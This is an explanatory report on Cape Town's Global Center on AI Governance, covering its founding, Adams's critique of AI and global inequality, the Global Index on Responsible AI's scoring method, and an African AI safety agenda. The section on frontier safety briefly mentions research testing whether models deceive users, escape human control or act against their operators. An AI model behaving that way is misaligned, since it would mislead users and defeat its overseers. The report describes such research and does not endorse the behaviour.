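# The Global Center on AI Governance in Cape Town: origins, research and influence

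## How the Center began and the argument behind it, to the end of 2024

The Global Center on AI Governance (the Center) is a small think tank in Cape Town, South Africa. Its staff study how governments, especially African ones, make rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and they teach and advise the people who write those rules. The Center is best known for the Global Index on Responsible AI (the Index), which scores countries on how well they protect human rights when they use and regulate AI. Its other main programme, the African Observatory on Responsible AI (the Observatory), covers research, training and policy work on the continent. The Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 50 people from 20 African countries taking a one-week human rights course at the University of Pretoria, and 20 people taking a twelve-week ethics and policy course at the University of Cape Town.

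"AI governance" means the laws, policies, standards and public bodies a society uses to steer AI. The Center uses "responsible AI" to mean designing, developing, using and governing AI in ways that respect and protect human rights. If a city buys face-recognition cameras, for example, a law on who may search the footage is governance. Whether the AI is responsible depends on whether the cameras and the law together protect residents' privacy and treat them equally. A country can therefore have extensive AI governance but little responsible AI.

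"Global South" loosely refers to the world's poorer countries, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and "Global North" to the richer ones. The Center also uses "Global Majority" and "Majority World". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, uses "Global Majority" for people and communities and "Global South" for states and institutions, and it is sensible to read the Center's usage the same way.

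### The projects that came first

Both of the Center's main programmes are older than the Center. Rachel Adams, its founder, led them at other institutions and brought them along.

Adams came to AI from human rights research. According to The Conversation, Adams worked on civil and political rights at the South African Human Rights Commission from 2012 to 2016, then spent five years at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a South African public research body. In 2021 Adams became a principal researcher at Research ICT Africa, a think tank on digital equality. In *The New Empire of AI*, Adams (2024) recalls a boardroom meeting in 2016, presumably at the HSRC, where the chief executive asked a group of social scientists whether anyone could explain AI. Many of those present found the subject remote from African worries such as food, housing and violence against women. A few years later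 Adams told an HSRC reporter that Africa had a chance to regulate AI by its own values, drawing on African human rights law or on ethical traditions that put the community at the centre.

The Observatory grew out of that interest. HSRC's *African Observatory on responsible AI*, an undated project listing, names Adams as leader of a three-person team funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). Adams left the HSRC in 2021, so the project cannot have stayed there long under the same leader. AI4D's *African Observatory on Responsible AI* lists Research ICT Africa as the host and Adams as principal investigator. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, gives 2022 as the founding year, but 2021 is the better date because the Observatory's first project report (2024) covers 2021 to 2023 and the Center spoke of three years' work at its launch.

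AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development) is the aid programme behind both projects. Its African branch began as a four-year partnership with Sweden's aid agency, worth 20 million Canadian dollars, according to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office joined later. Policy research was one of the branch's three lines of work. AI4D Africa's *African Observatory on Responsible AI* describes the Observatory's task within it as making Africa a leading voice in global debates on the subject, promoting AI policies and laws that fit local conditions, and training researchers across the continent who could influence them.

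The Index followed in December 2022. Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI* names Research ICT Africa as the lead institution and gives a target of 120 countries. According to the Africa Policy Research Institute, Adams was simultaneously principal investigator of the Index, project lead of the Observatory and director of a third AI4D project, the Just AI Centre. Research ICT Africa was still posting news of both the Index and the Observatory on its website in the autumn of 2023.

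### Founding and launch

Sources give different dates for the Center's founding. A speaker's biography from the Oxford Internet Institute, *Dr. Rachel Adams*, gives 2023. In the annual report, the two founders, Adams and the lawyer Fola Adeleke, write that they began in early 2024. The Org's career profile, *Fola Adeleke*, dates Adeleke's term as executive director from January of that year. The first articles on the Center's website, including Adams's introduction to the new organisation, are dated 13 May 2024. AI4D Africa's *Introducing the Global Center on AI Governance* (2024) followed on 7 June, and the Center published the first Index later that month.

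The Center was at work by January 2024 and public by mid-May, but its real debut came with the Index in June. The 2023 date could refer to a legal registration or to the decision to leave Research ICT Africa. Early 2024 is the safer date because it comes from the founders.

Adams became chief executive. Adeleke, who has a doctorate in international investment law and human rights from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, became executive director and took charge of the Observatory. The Center's annual report lists three directors: the two founders and, from outside the management, Crain Soudien, an emeritus professor at the University of Cape Town who studies race, class and gender in education.

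The Center's stated mission is to "reduce global inequalities exacerbated by AI". At the launch, Adams said that people and governments in the Majority World have far less power than others to set the terms of the debate on AI, and that the Center would try to reduce this imbalance with local research. The Center also called itself Africa's first dedicated think tank on AI governance. The HSRC and Research ICT Africa had both worked on the subject for years, but among many other subjects.

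### The African Union's strategy

While the Center was opening, the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, was finishing its first common policy on AI. Adams helped to write the policy, though it is hard to establish how much of it.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building the capabilities it needs, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. These contain fifteen areas of action. The AU wants each member government to declare AI a national priority, write a national AI strategy, set up institutions to govern the technology and find domestic money for it. It also wants them to train specialists and keep them in Africa, support start-ups, and write flexible rules for the safety and security of advanced systems. The strategy's ethical principles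 are based on regional and international human rights law and include ubuntu, an African ethic that values the community over the individual. The AU Commission also took on tasks of its own, including a five-year implementation plan, African-led research on AI's long-term risks and an annual conference on AI safety and security.

The strategy does not bind governments. The AU presented it as guidance when communications ministers unanimously endorsed it at an online meeting from 11 to 13 June 2024 (African Union, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact*, 2024). The Executive Council, which consists of member states' ministers, adopted it at its session in Accra on 18 and 19 July. CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024) quotes the AU's infrastructure commissioner, Amani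 Abou-Zeid, as saying on 19 July that the council had approved it the day before. The AU posted the text on 9 August. The OECD's policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), gives the implementation period as 2025 to 2030.

Abou-Zeid led the drafting. Souhila Amazouz, an AU digital policy officer, oversaw the coordination of the technical team, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave technical support. The acknowledgments give nobody the title of drafter. They thank more than forty other people for "substantive contributions and inputs", nearly all of them officials of AU bodies, regional blocs and UN agencies. Adams is the last name on the list, next to Lishan Adam and Linda Bonyo, and these three appear without any institution.

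The African Union confirms that Adams contributed substantively to the strategy, but the biographies describe a larger role. Those from the World Economic Forum and the Oxford Internet Institute call Adams "one of the lead drafters", and the one from Globethics says Adams "co-led the drafting". The Center's annual report uses "co-lead drafter" and dates the appointment to August 2024, a month after the Executive Council had adopted the strategy. August is probably when the AU posted the document, to which the report links. People usually supply their own biographies, so these four descriptions are not independent. Adams's place at the end of the list, among people with no institution, would fit an outside expert whom the AU brought in to draft, but it would fit one who sent comments equally well.

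### The argument of *The New Empire of AI*

The Center's mission is based on the premise that AI makes global inequality worse. Adams argues this in a book begun before the Center existed. An old staff page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from Adams's years at Research ICT Africa, already mentions a monograph on the imperial forces at work in AI. The British publisher Polity released the hardback on 22 November 2024. Library catalogues that list the book as Adams (2025) use the imprint year.

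Adams's argument starts with the ownership of AI. A handful of companies, including Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Alibaba, direct AI research for profit, and Adams thinks a story about AI's promise to all humanity hid this. The turning point in the book is the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2016, where the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, announced a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with AI at its centre. Cyril Ramaphosa, then South Africa's deputy president, attended and came home with a mandate to put the idea into national policy. Governments elsewhere felt the same pressure. In Adams's account, they were joining a race that the rich countries and China had already shaped, and countries that could not keep up would fall in the ranking of world powers.

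The economic argument in *AI Is Bad News for the Global South* (Adams, 2024), an article of 17 December 2024, relies on a 2017 forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. China, North America and Europe would receive 84 percent of the gain, Latin America 3 percent, and Africa, Oceania and the poorer parts of Asia together 8 percent. McKinsey, another consulting firm, later forecast that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) would add up to $4.4 trillion a year, with the least growth in agriculture, Africa's largest sector. The African Union cites the same $15.7 trillion in its strategy as a sign of how much there is to gain.

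Adams argues that poor countries mostly can't catch up by adopting what others build, though in principle they could. Only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and African women are 32 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet. Developers train most generative systems on English, so the output is often poor elsewhere, and local firms have to put at least twice the effort into retraining and testing to get something usable. Adams also warns that as machines become cheaper than low-wage labour, work that companies once sent to poor countries goes back to rich ones.

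The book adds an account of what the Global South contributes to AI. Adams devotes a chapter each to AI's physical supply chain, labour, whether systems suit the places that use them (with a section on biometrics), and language. In an interview with the Conflict Tipping podcast, she gives the examples of data labelling (sorting by hand the material that AI learns from) and electronic waste.

*The Global Empire of AI* (2025), the University of Cape Town's account of a launch event it hosted, compares the AI industry with colonial empires. In this comparison, AI companies' talk of doing good resembles the civilising mission that colonial powers used to justify themselves. The industry takes minerals, data and digital labour, much as empires took raw materials and labour and left dependence behind. Software now sorts people by algorithm, where colonial officials sorted them by race. Adams also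 sees something new, a power that needs no territory and reaches into people's everyday decisions and feelings. The account also presents talk of AI as a threat to human existence with suspicion, as part of the contest between the United States and China. This criticism concerns the motives of some who raise the alarm and leaves open whether the danger is real.

Adams wants to halt AI's present course, change the incentives behind it, and move its production and use away from wealthy nations. The last full chapter covers the limits of AI ethics, the duties of governments and a different kind of leadership. The proposals in the podcast are more ordinary: international regulation, more expertise in the Global South and stronger oversight bodies. The Center's research, courses and advice closely match these proposals. Moving AI production away from wealthy nations is much harder. Kraus reports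 in *AI risks making global inequality worse* that Africa's 54 countries together drew 0.05 percent of the world's private AI investment in 2024, and that nine of more than 2,000 newly funded AI companies were African.

Adams worked on both the book and the AU strategy, but there is some tension between them. The strategy urges governments to make AI a national priority because of its promise, while the book warns about governments that did so. They agree on the need for capability, because production can spread to African countries only if they have the electricity, computing power, data and specialists that the AU asks them to build.

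### How well the argument holds

Early readers were friendly. The publisher quotes *The Parliament Magazine*, which accepted that AI is an empire in the making and no great equaliser. It also prints praise from the novelist Chen Qiufan, the South African computer scientist Vukosi Marivate and Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab in India is a partner of the Center. The hosts at the University of Cape Town, where Adams is an honorary research associate, adopted the whole comparison with empire and asked what a technology that served care and solidarity would look like. None of these readers disputed any step of the argument, but people rarely do so in endorsements or at launch events, so their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

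Kallot (2025), head of the data company Amini, takes a more hopeful view, though not in response to the book. Kallot expects poorer countries to use AI as an equaliser and thinks the real AI revolution will happen in cities like Accra and Nairobi. Adams knows of such cases. A researcher in Tanzania is building an app that advises farmers on crop diseases and markets, and a laboratory in Ghana is working on tools to detect unsafe food. But Adams says these projects are still few and small, and that it is unclear whether AI will transform African economies as its promoters predict.

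The claim about unequal gains holds up fairly well. China, North America and Europe already produced about two-thirds of world output (at market exchange rates) when PwC made its forecast, so an 84 percent share of the gains would widen the gap. But the forecast comes from one consultancy's model, five years before ChatGPT. The gains also don't divide neatly between old empires and old colonies, because China is among the winners. Adams treats China as a new power at the centre of the race, which preserves the point about concentration but somewhat weakens the historical parallel.

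The South African evidence is much weaker. Adams writes that the country's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, has risen since Ramaphosa called for a presidential commission on the new technologies in 2018, and that the promise of inclusive growth has therefore failed so far. Even if the rise is real, the pandemic and long power cuts of those years could explain it. Adams also says that African uses of AI were still limited in scale in 2024, so AI could hardly have affected a national figure. And the coefficient measures inequality within a country, while the book's main thesis is about inequality between countries.

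Adams's argument most needs support where it moves from smaller gains to actual losses. She argues both that AI is hard to use in poor countries and that it will destroy jobs there. Both can be true if companies in rich countries automate work they used to send abroad, and call centre work is an obvious candidate. But the article gives no figure for work moving back. The closest it offers is a World Bank estimate that generative AI puts up to 5 percent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean at risk of full automation. That is an upper bound on what might happen, and where the automation would have to happen locally, the poor connections and ill-suited software that limit the gains would also slow the job losses.

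## The first Global Index on Responsible AI, June 2024

Adams's economic argument relied on forecasts by consulting firms, but the Center collected its own evidence for the Index. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) scored 138 countries, 41 of them African, on activity between November 2021 and November 2023. It launched in Washington on 13 June 2024.

Adams (2022), in *Designing a Rights-based Global Index on Responsible AI*, justified using human rights as the yardstick by pointing out that even the most legitimate uses of AI had harmed people, and that nobody yet knew AI's full effects on different societies. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, added the practical reason that governments have already accepted human rights and often written them into national law. A low-scoring government therefore can't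 easily object that the Center invented the standard.

### From evidence to score

The Index covers 19 topics in three dimensions. Seven topics concern human rights, including gender equality, children's rights, privacy and labour protection. Nine concern governance, such as national AI policy, impact assessments, safety, and redress for people whom AI has harmed. The last three concern state capacities, which are public sector skills, competition authorities and international cooperation.

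On every topic, researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, called pillars:

- **Government frameworks** are national laws, policies, strategies or guidelines that address the topic, whether binding or not. Croatia's 2022 amendment to its labour law, which regulates decisions that algorithms make about platform workers, is one.
- **Government actions** are steps to develop a framework or carry it out, or other official projects on the topic. A draft law counted as an action, and researchers assessed one action per topic.
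- **Work by non-state actors** comes from universities, civil society groups and companies. One example is a study of gender bias in AI assistants by Strathmore University in Kenya.

One researcher in each country filled in a questionnaire with 98 questions on each of 19 topics, 1,862 in all. The team turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100 for each topic on each of three pillars, then averaged the topic scores within each pillar. It then multiplied each pillar score by a coefficient for the country and added the three results using fixed weights.

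It is possible to work out the weights from Georgia's results. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024) gives the country 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for actions, 16.69 for non-state work and 17.83 overall. (IDFI is a Georgian research institute that oversaw the data collection in 12 countries.) Weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent reproduce the total exactly, and no other plausible round figures do. So the formula appears to be:

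Score = 0.4 × (frameworks × coefficient) + 0.4 × (actions × coefficient) + 0.2 × (non-state work × coefficient)

The coefficients come from six international data series. Four are World Bank ratings of the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and control of corruption. The other two are ratings by the American organisation Freedom House of freedom of expression and belief, and freedom to form associations. Presumably the World Bank series adjust the two government pillars and the Freedom House series adjust the third, since the team wanted to capture how effective governments are and how freely other groups can work.

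Here is an invented example of two countries with identical evidence. Country A has strong institutions and wide freedoms, and country B has neither.

| | Raw score, both countries | A's coefficient | A's adjusted score | B's coefficient | B's adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks (40%) | 60 | 0.90 | 54 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Actions (40%) | 40 | 0.90 | 36 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Non-state work (20%) | 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.40 | 20 |
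| Total | 50 | | 45.5 | | 24 |

Country A gets nearly twice the score of country B, although researchers found exactly the same laws, programmes and university projects in both.

### The results

The Netherlands ranked first, followed by Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Center's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024). The German development ministry noted in BMZ Digital.Global's *Launch of the Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) that Germany did well on 17 of the 19 topics.

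The leaders scored above 75 out of 100, but two-thirds of all countries scored 25 or less and another quarter scored between 25 and 50, leaving about a dozen above 50. Adams and colleagues concluded that nearly 6 billion people lived in countries without adequate measures to protect their rights, though the populations they list for countries scoring 50 or less add up to 6.3 billion. They don't explain why a score of 50 should count as adequate, so the low scores are a better guide than the population figure.

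Africa needed more support than any other region. Adams and colleagues added that governments can be expected to have other priorities where people hardly use AI. But they also found that Rwanda and Senegal had included better public purchasing of AI in their national plans, six African governments had projects on gender and AI, and universities in at least thirteen African countries were working on responsible AI.

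The most useful finding is that countries often had AI governance but little responsible AI. About 39 percent of the countries had a national AI strategy, and in most of those countries it was the main or only government document on the subject. Most strategies were unenforceable, and few covered a broad range of rights. Of the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50, 79 percent had a national AI strategy.

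Specific protections were much rarer. Governments had frameworks on impact assessments in 43 countries, redress in 35, technical safety in 34 and labour protection in 33. Only seven of the labour frameworks were enforceable laws. Just 24 countries had a framework on gender and AI, and 24 had one on public purchasing. Outside government, researchers found at least one university, company or civil society group working on gender and AI in 67 countries.

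### State quality or AI policy

The coefficients are the most questionable part of the method, but there was a good reason for them. The researchers did not judge how well a law or programme worked, so without the coefficients a government could climb the ranking by publishing rules it had no means to enforce. Similarly, a right to challenge an algorithm's decision is little use where courts are corrupt. LIRNEasia, the Sri Lankan think tank that supervised researchers in 15 Asian countries, makes the same case in *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), arguing that the adjustment puts the evidence in context and shows how effective each pillar is nationally.

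But none of the six series is about AI; they record what people think of a state's governance in general. The World Bank compiles them from household and firm surveys and expert assessments, with 35 sources in all according to *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), its guide to the method. Because the Center applied the coefficients to whole pillars, a country got the same discount on children's rights as on technical safety, even if it had a capable regulator for one and no regulator for the other.

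The coefficient also introduces some double counting. Adams and colleagues already used government actions as a proxy for how well frameworks performed, so a government that wrote a law and then did nothing would lose points on actions, and the coefficient could lower its score again for weak government.

This matters most for the countries the Center wants to help. Richer states tend to have both more AI policies and better ratings for their institutions, so multiplying the two widens their lead over poorer states. An AI ministry can write a better law within a year or two, but it can do little about its country's reputation for corruption. LIRNEasia reports that the team wanted the method to reflect each country's resources and circumstances, and the coefficients work against that aim.

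The final score thus measures AI policy and state quality together, and you can't tell from the ranking alone how much each contributed. The top five are all rich democracies with well-regarded institutions, which you would expect whichever contributed more. Ranking the countries again on the raw evidence would be a simple test. The Center dropped the coefficients in the second edition, partly to make the scores easier to interpret.

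### Paper and practice

In *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a review of nine indexes for the Portulans Institute, Puerta Pereira (2025) praises the Center's large research network and the range of its data. The review also lists two limitations: the Index measures stated commitments and policies, and it depends on self-reported data. The first is right, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge it. They did not measure whether AI systems in a country met responsible standards, or what the big technology companies did there. The second is only partly right. Governments did not fill in the questionnaires, but researchers who rely on public documents mostly see what governments have chosen to publish.

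Binding laws scored higher than guidelines in the first edition. Adeleke and colleagues still describe its treatment of frameworks as "existence-based", meaning that scores depended mainly on whether a framework existed and whether its type made it enforceable, and much less on its content.

Georgia earned much of its score from a few documents. It had no national AI policy, but an order by the president of its central bank on managing the risks of statistical and AI models covered five of the nine governance topics, although it applied only to banking and finance. The country's data protection law also counted because of an article on automated decisions, which doesn't mention AI by name. Georgia scored 28.30 on frameworks and 7.93 on actions, so frameworks supplied more than 60 percent of its total.

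International cooperation was the best-scoring topic in every region. Most countries that scored well cited their adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states had adopted in November 2021. Because every member state made this commitment, it doesn't show which countries act on it. IDFI says the commitment also helped Georgia get a relatively good score on capacities.

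The Index also had no way to subtract points for harm. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The scandal predates the period the Index covers, and may be one reason the Netherlands later had so many safeguards. But a similar scandal in 2022 would not by itself have lowered the country's score, and could even have raised it if new rules had followed. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, warns in a foreword to the second edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), that an index that only counted frameworks would contribute to the illusion of progress.

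### One researcher per country

The Center hired people who knew each country's laws, institutions and languages, knowledge that a team in Cape Town could not have had for 138 countries. But this made the Center depend heavily on one person in each country, who had to cover everything from labour law to technical safety.

LIRNEasia's staff approved or rejected each questionnaire against a set of guidelines, sent it to reviewers, and returned the reviewers' comments to the researcher. Adams and colleagues say that a global team then reviewed all the data. The Center also published the country data, so a ministry or a rival researcher can look up the evidence and dispute it.

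These checks catch misread laws more reliably than overlooked ones, because a reviewer abroad may not know that a document exists. A second researcher working independently in a sample of countries would have shown how often two people reach the same answers. The amount of data collected does not show this. According to the Dutch government's website NL Digital Government, the researchers collected more than two million data points, but 1,862 questions in 138 countries make only about 257,000 answers. The larger figure must include something else, perhaps the sources and notes attached to each answer.

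A single oversight could move a country several places. Each topic is a nineteenth of a pillar, so if researchers missed a framework that deserved full marks, the country would lose 5.3 points on that pillar and 2.1 on the total, or about 1 point on the total if its coefficient were 0.5. Georgia ranked 60th with 17.83 points, so the 78 countries below it were on average less than a quarter of a point apart. At that spacing, losing 1 point would mean a drop of four or five places. The real gaps will vary, but the difference between 80th and 85th place means little.

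The only mistake the Center publicly apologised for was an inaccurate map of Palestine (*Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2024). The error was politically embarrassing but unrelated to the scores.

### Other indexes and the limits of ranking

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Puerta Pereira's review lists about 40 indicators for it, including supercomputers, broadband quality and the number of AI companies worth over a billion dollars. Ethics and regulation make up one of its ten dimensions. A government that is well equipped to use AI on its citizens could score well while giving them few ways to object.

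The AI and Democratic Values Index is more like the Global Index. Its publisher, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, asks 12 questions about each country, such as whether it has an independent body to oversee AI and a legal right to algorithmic transparency. Each yes earns one point and each partial yes half a point. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covers 80 countries and ranks Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest. Only the last two are also in the Global Index's top five. The rankings differ partly because the indexes cover different years and partly because they ask different questions. Several of CAIDP's questions give points for endorsing international principles, so its index can also reward commitments that exist only on paper.

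Even with perfect data, the order of countries depends on choices, such as how to weight the pillars, that have no correct answer. In the Center's Index, Japan scored fairly low on frameworks and high on actions, while Slovenia did the reverse. They had similar totals because the two pillars have the same weight. If the Center had given more weight to frameworks, Slovenia would have gained on Japan even though neither government had changed anything. The founder of the Paris Peace Forum, which gave the project an award in 2022, wrote in a foreword that all indexes are "more akin to the famous sausage factory than any scientific protocol", though he considered this one solid. A government that wants to improve can learn more from its separate topic scores and the documents behind them than from its rank.

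## African research, AI safety and funding, 2025 to early 2026

The Index relies on documents that governments and organisations publish. In 2025 the Center also studied what ordinary people know about AI, starting in South Africa, and expanded its work on AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

### What South Africans know about AI

The HSRC has run the South African Social Attitudes Survey every year since 2003, with a representative sample of people aged 16 and over. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI questions that the Center designed for the 2024/25 round. Fieldworkers held 3,095 interviews across all nine provinces, each in the person's preferred official language. They asked how people had learned about AI, how they felt about its effects, and how much they trusted the institutions that use it.

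*One in three South Africans have never heard of AI*, published in The Conversation in 2025, reports that 37 percent of respondents had never heard of AI and another 36 percent knew very little about it. Most information about AI came through social media. Only 4 percent learned about it in formal education, and 2 percent at work or in professional training.

Nearly 47 percent thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, and 40 percent had no clear leaning. Only 27 percent knew more than "very little" about AI, so if the 47 percent is a share of everyone interviewed, at least a fifth of respondents viewed AI positively while knowing very little about it. Their approval seems to reflect hope more than experience. People hoped big technology companies would bring jobs and connectivity, and they trusted the government most when it used AI in health and education. But they also wanted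 limits there, such as no AI caring for people without supervision. They worried about scams, children's exposure to harmful content, and machines taking their jobs.

Google and the polling firm Ipsos got a very different result, with 70 percent of South African adults in their survey having used an AI chatbot, iAfrica reports. An earlier round covered only people who were online, according to Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI*, and the later one probably did too. The HSRC interviewed people in rural and urban areas across a range of incomes, so its figures are a better guide to the whole country. Some respondents may also use a chatbot without connecting it to the term "AI".

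According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the survey focused particularly on gendered experiences, but the researchers' article in The Conversation gives no separate figures for women and men.

The paper recommends teaching people about AI in everyday language, including older people who have left school. Its examples are a free online course for teachers in India and a play about a robot, produced by a South African university with a theatre company and a high school. Low awareness is a problem for a government writing a national AI strategy, because people can't comment on something they have never heard of. But the survey doesn't show whether courses or plays would help, and people need protection from scams whether or not they understand the technology behind them.

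### The case for an African approach to AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI would do more damage in Africa, even though fewer people use it there, because many African countries have weaker institutions and infrastructure to absorb the harm. It sorts the risks as the *International AI Safety Report* does, into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society. Seven of the paper's 25 authors are from the Center and one is from IDRC, which funds the Center.

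Their main concerns about malicious use are elections and public order. They say AI-altered audio and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections and worsened ethnic tensions. Officials struggle to correct convincing fakes where many rural people have little contact with government. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write material meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Governments can misuse AI as well. Ugandan police said face-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared what else a government with a poor human rights record might do with the cameras.

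Malfunctions are more likely because developers train the leading models mostly on Western data. According to the paper, Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts 77 percent of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, it failed to flag hate speech. Power cuts add to the problem, for instance when a clinic relies on AI for diagnosis.

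The wider effects include job losses and electronic waste. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, and outsourcing brings Ghana about $200 million. Adams's earlier argument had little evidence of actual job losses. The paper adds one case, a chatbot at the African telecoms company MTN that has affected the number of call centre staff, but doesn't give the number of jobs lost. Because an African company automated these jobs itself, the case doesn't show work moving back to rich countries, but it suggests that companies can automate locally despite poor infrastructure. The paper counts only 11 African countries with a national law, policy or regulation on electronic waste.

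The paper shows that Africans already face many of these harms, but its claim that the harms are worse in Africa is less convincing, because most of its examples have no comparison with another region. Some examples have little to do with AI. The rumours that led people to attack health workers during the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 came before generative AI was widely available, and the 840 million cyber threats that Kenya recorded in three months include attacks of every kind. The argument is strongest on missing defences, because a deepfake in Kiswahili or Oromo can spread further if nobody has built a tool to detect it.

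The paper uses the first Index to show how few defences there are. Researchers found activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, and only Kenya had evidence from all three pillars. Even Kenya's evidence was thin, as its digital masterplan said only that a future AI strategy should make systems safe. The data end in November 2023, so they don't include South Africa's 2024 draft framework. More general laws are common, though, with data protection laws in 36 African countries and cybercrime or cybersecurity laws in 39.

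Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied speeches, press releases and national strategies, and likewise found African governments much more interested in AI's opportunities than in its safety. They thank Jonathan Shock, who co-wrote the safety paper, for comments, but they used different evidence, so their study still adds some support to the finding.

### How this differs from frontier safety

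Much AI safety research is about "frontier" models, the most advanced at any given time. Researchers test whether these models could help someone build a weapon, deceive the people using them or escape human control. Segun and colleagues include these models but define safety more broadly, as concern with significant threats from AI to people and the environment. Under this definition, safety problems include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal traders and a dump full of discarded computer hardware.

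The paper uses the phrase "loss of control" differently from frontier research, where it usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The section under that heading covers autonomous weapons, armed groups that might hijack military AI, and private military contractors who use AI without oversight. The paper cites an Anthropic study of models acting against their operators, but only to support a remark about the limits of current language models.

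There are good reasons for the broad definition. An African government can regulate police cameras and credit scoring now, but it has little say over how a company in California trains a model. If only rich countries define the field, they may also neglect the harms that poorer countries face first. The drawback of the breadth is that the paper doesn't rank the risks, so a minister with a small budget can't tell where to start. Being far from where a dangerous frontier model is built also doesn't protect a country from it. It is odd that the paper gives frontier risks so little space when it accepts that they are universal.

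Their plan has five parts:

1. Base AI safety policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute to test locally built models, study risks and obtain the computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach the public about AI through schools, online courses and media campaigns.
4. Build early warning systems for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with test sets in at least 25 African languages.
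5. Hold a yearly African Union forum for at least ten years, which would report on risks and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African countries.

The forum's negotiating role may be the most valuable idea, since few African countries are big enough markets to win concessions alone. The early warning system is riskier. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories, and the paper calls for the authorities to act on its warnings. The paper also warns that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition and might misuse AI for surveillance. It doesn't say who would control the system, and the plan has no budget.

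### The African Hub and the Global South Network

The Center and the University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security (the African Hub) around the G20 ministerial meetings in Cape Town in September and October 2025. Shock and Adams co-lead it. According to IDRC, it is the twelfth AI4D laboratory at public universities in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to specialise in policy and governance. It partly fills the role of the proposed safety institute, but as a university laboratory it presumably can't compel companies to hand over models for testing.

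AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly than the paper does, as technical work to make systems reliable and avoid new harms. It defines security as defending systems against deliberate attack. At the launch, Adams said the first job was to work out which methods suit these risks and how to address the risks with available resources.

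One of the African Hub's main projects is nevertheless mostly social research. Its staff are building a classification and a register of the harms AI does to women and girls. They gather the material in "learning circles" with community organisations, and plan to focus on South Africa and India. The register might include harms described in the safety paper, such as sexual deepfakes and faked content meant to discredit women in politics and journalism. A register like this can reveal kinds of harm that lawmakers have overlooked, but it can't measure how common they are, because women with no link to a participating organisation will rarely appear in it. The Center was still developing the register in 2026.

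In February 2026 the Center helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The other organisers included Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. The network has 15 members, mostly research and civil society organisations, though one is the AI laboratory of the technology company Cognizant. Members plan to assess AI harms with the communities affected and to share what they learn across regions. The Center's annual report describes these aims but no findings yet.

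### Generative AI in development projects

The Center also worked with people building AI tools in poorer countries. In 2023 the Gates Foundation gave more than $7.5 million to 50 projects that applied generative AI to social and economic problems in Africa, Asia and South America. The average grant of about $150,000 was enough for a pilot but probably not for a large trial.

The foundation appointed the Center to lead a group of experts, with Digital Futures Lab and ITS Rio, to help the project teams with research and writing. The Center then reviewed the evidence on whether generative AI was useful for these problems, whether it was safe in low- and middle-income countries, and what prevented people from using it safely and fairly. The Center lists these questions in its annual report and calls the findings "critically important", but doesn't say what they are.

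A related article in *Nature Computational Science* (2026) has almost 70 authors and draws on the experience of researchers who used the technology. According to the Center's summary, AI could do a great deal for the UN's development goals, but developers face serious barriers when they try to build fair, locally adapted systems with few resources. The claim about barriers is more reliable than the claim about benefits, because developers know well what held them up but have reasons to be optimistic about their own tools. Showing a benefit would require comparing users with similar people who did not use the tools. The Center was also not an independent reviewer, since it had helped the projects write up their results and worked for the foundation that funded them.

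In 2025 and early 2026, the Center repeated its courses with the universities of Cape Town and Pretoria and added one on the economics of AI with the University of the Witwatersrand. It also opened a free online course that was planned for 200 people and drew more than 1,000 registrations.

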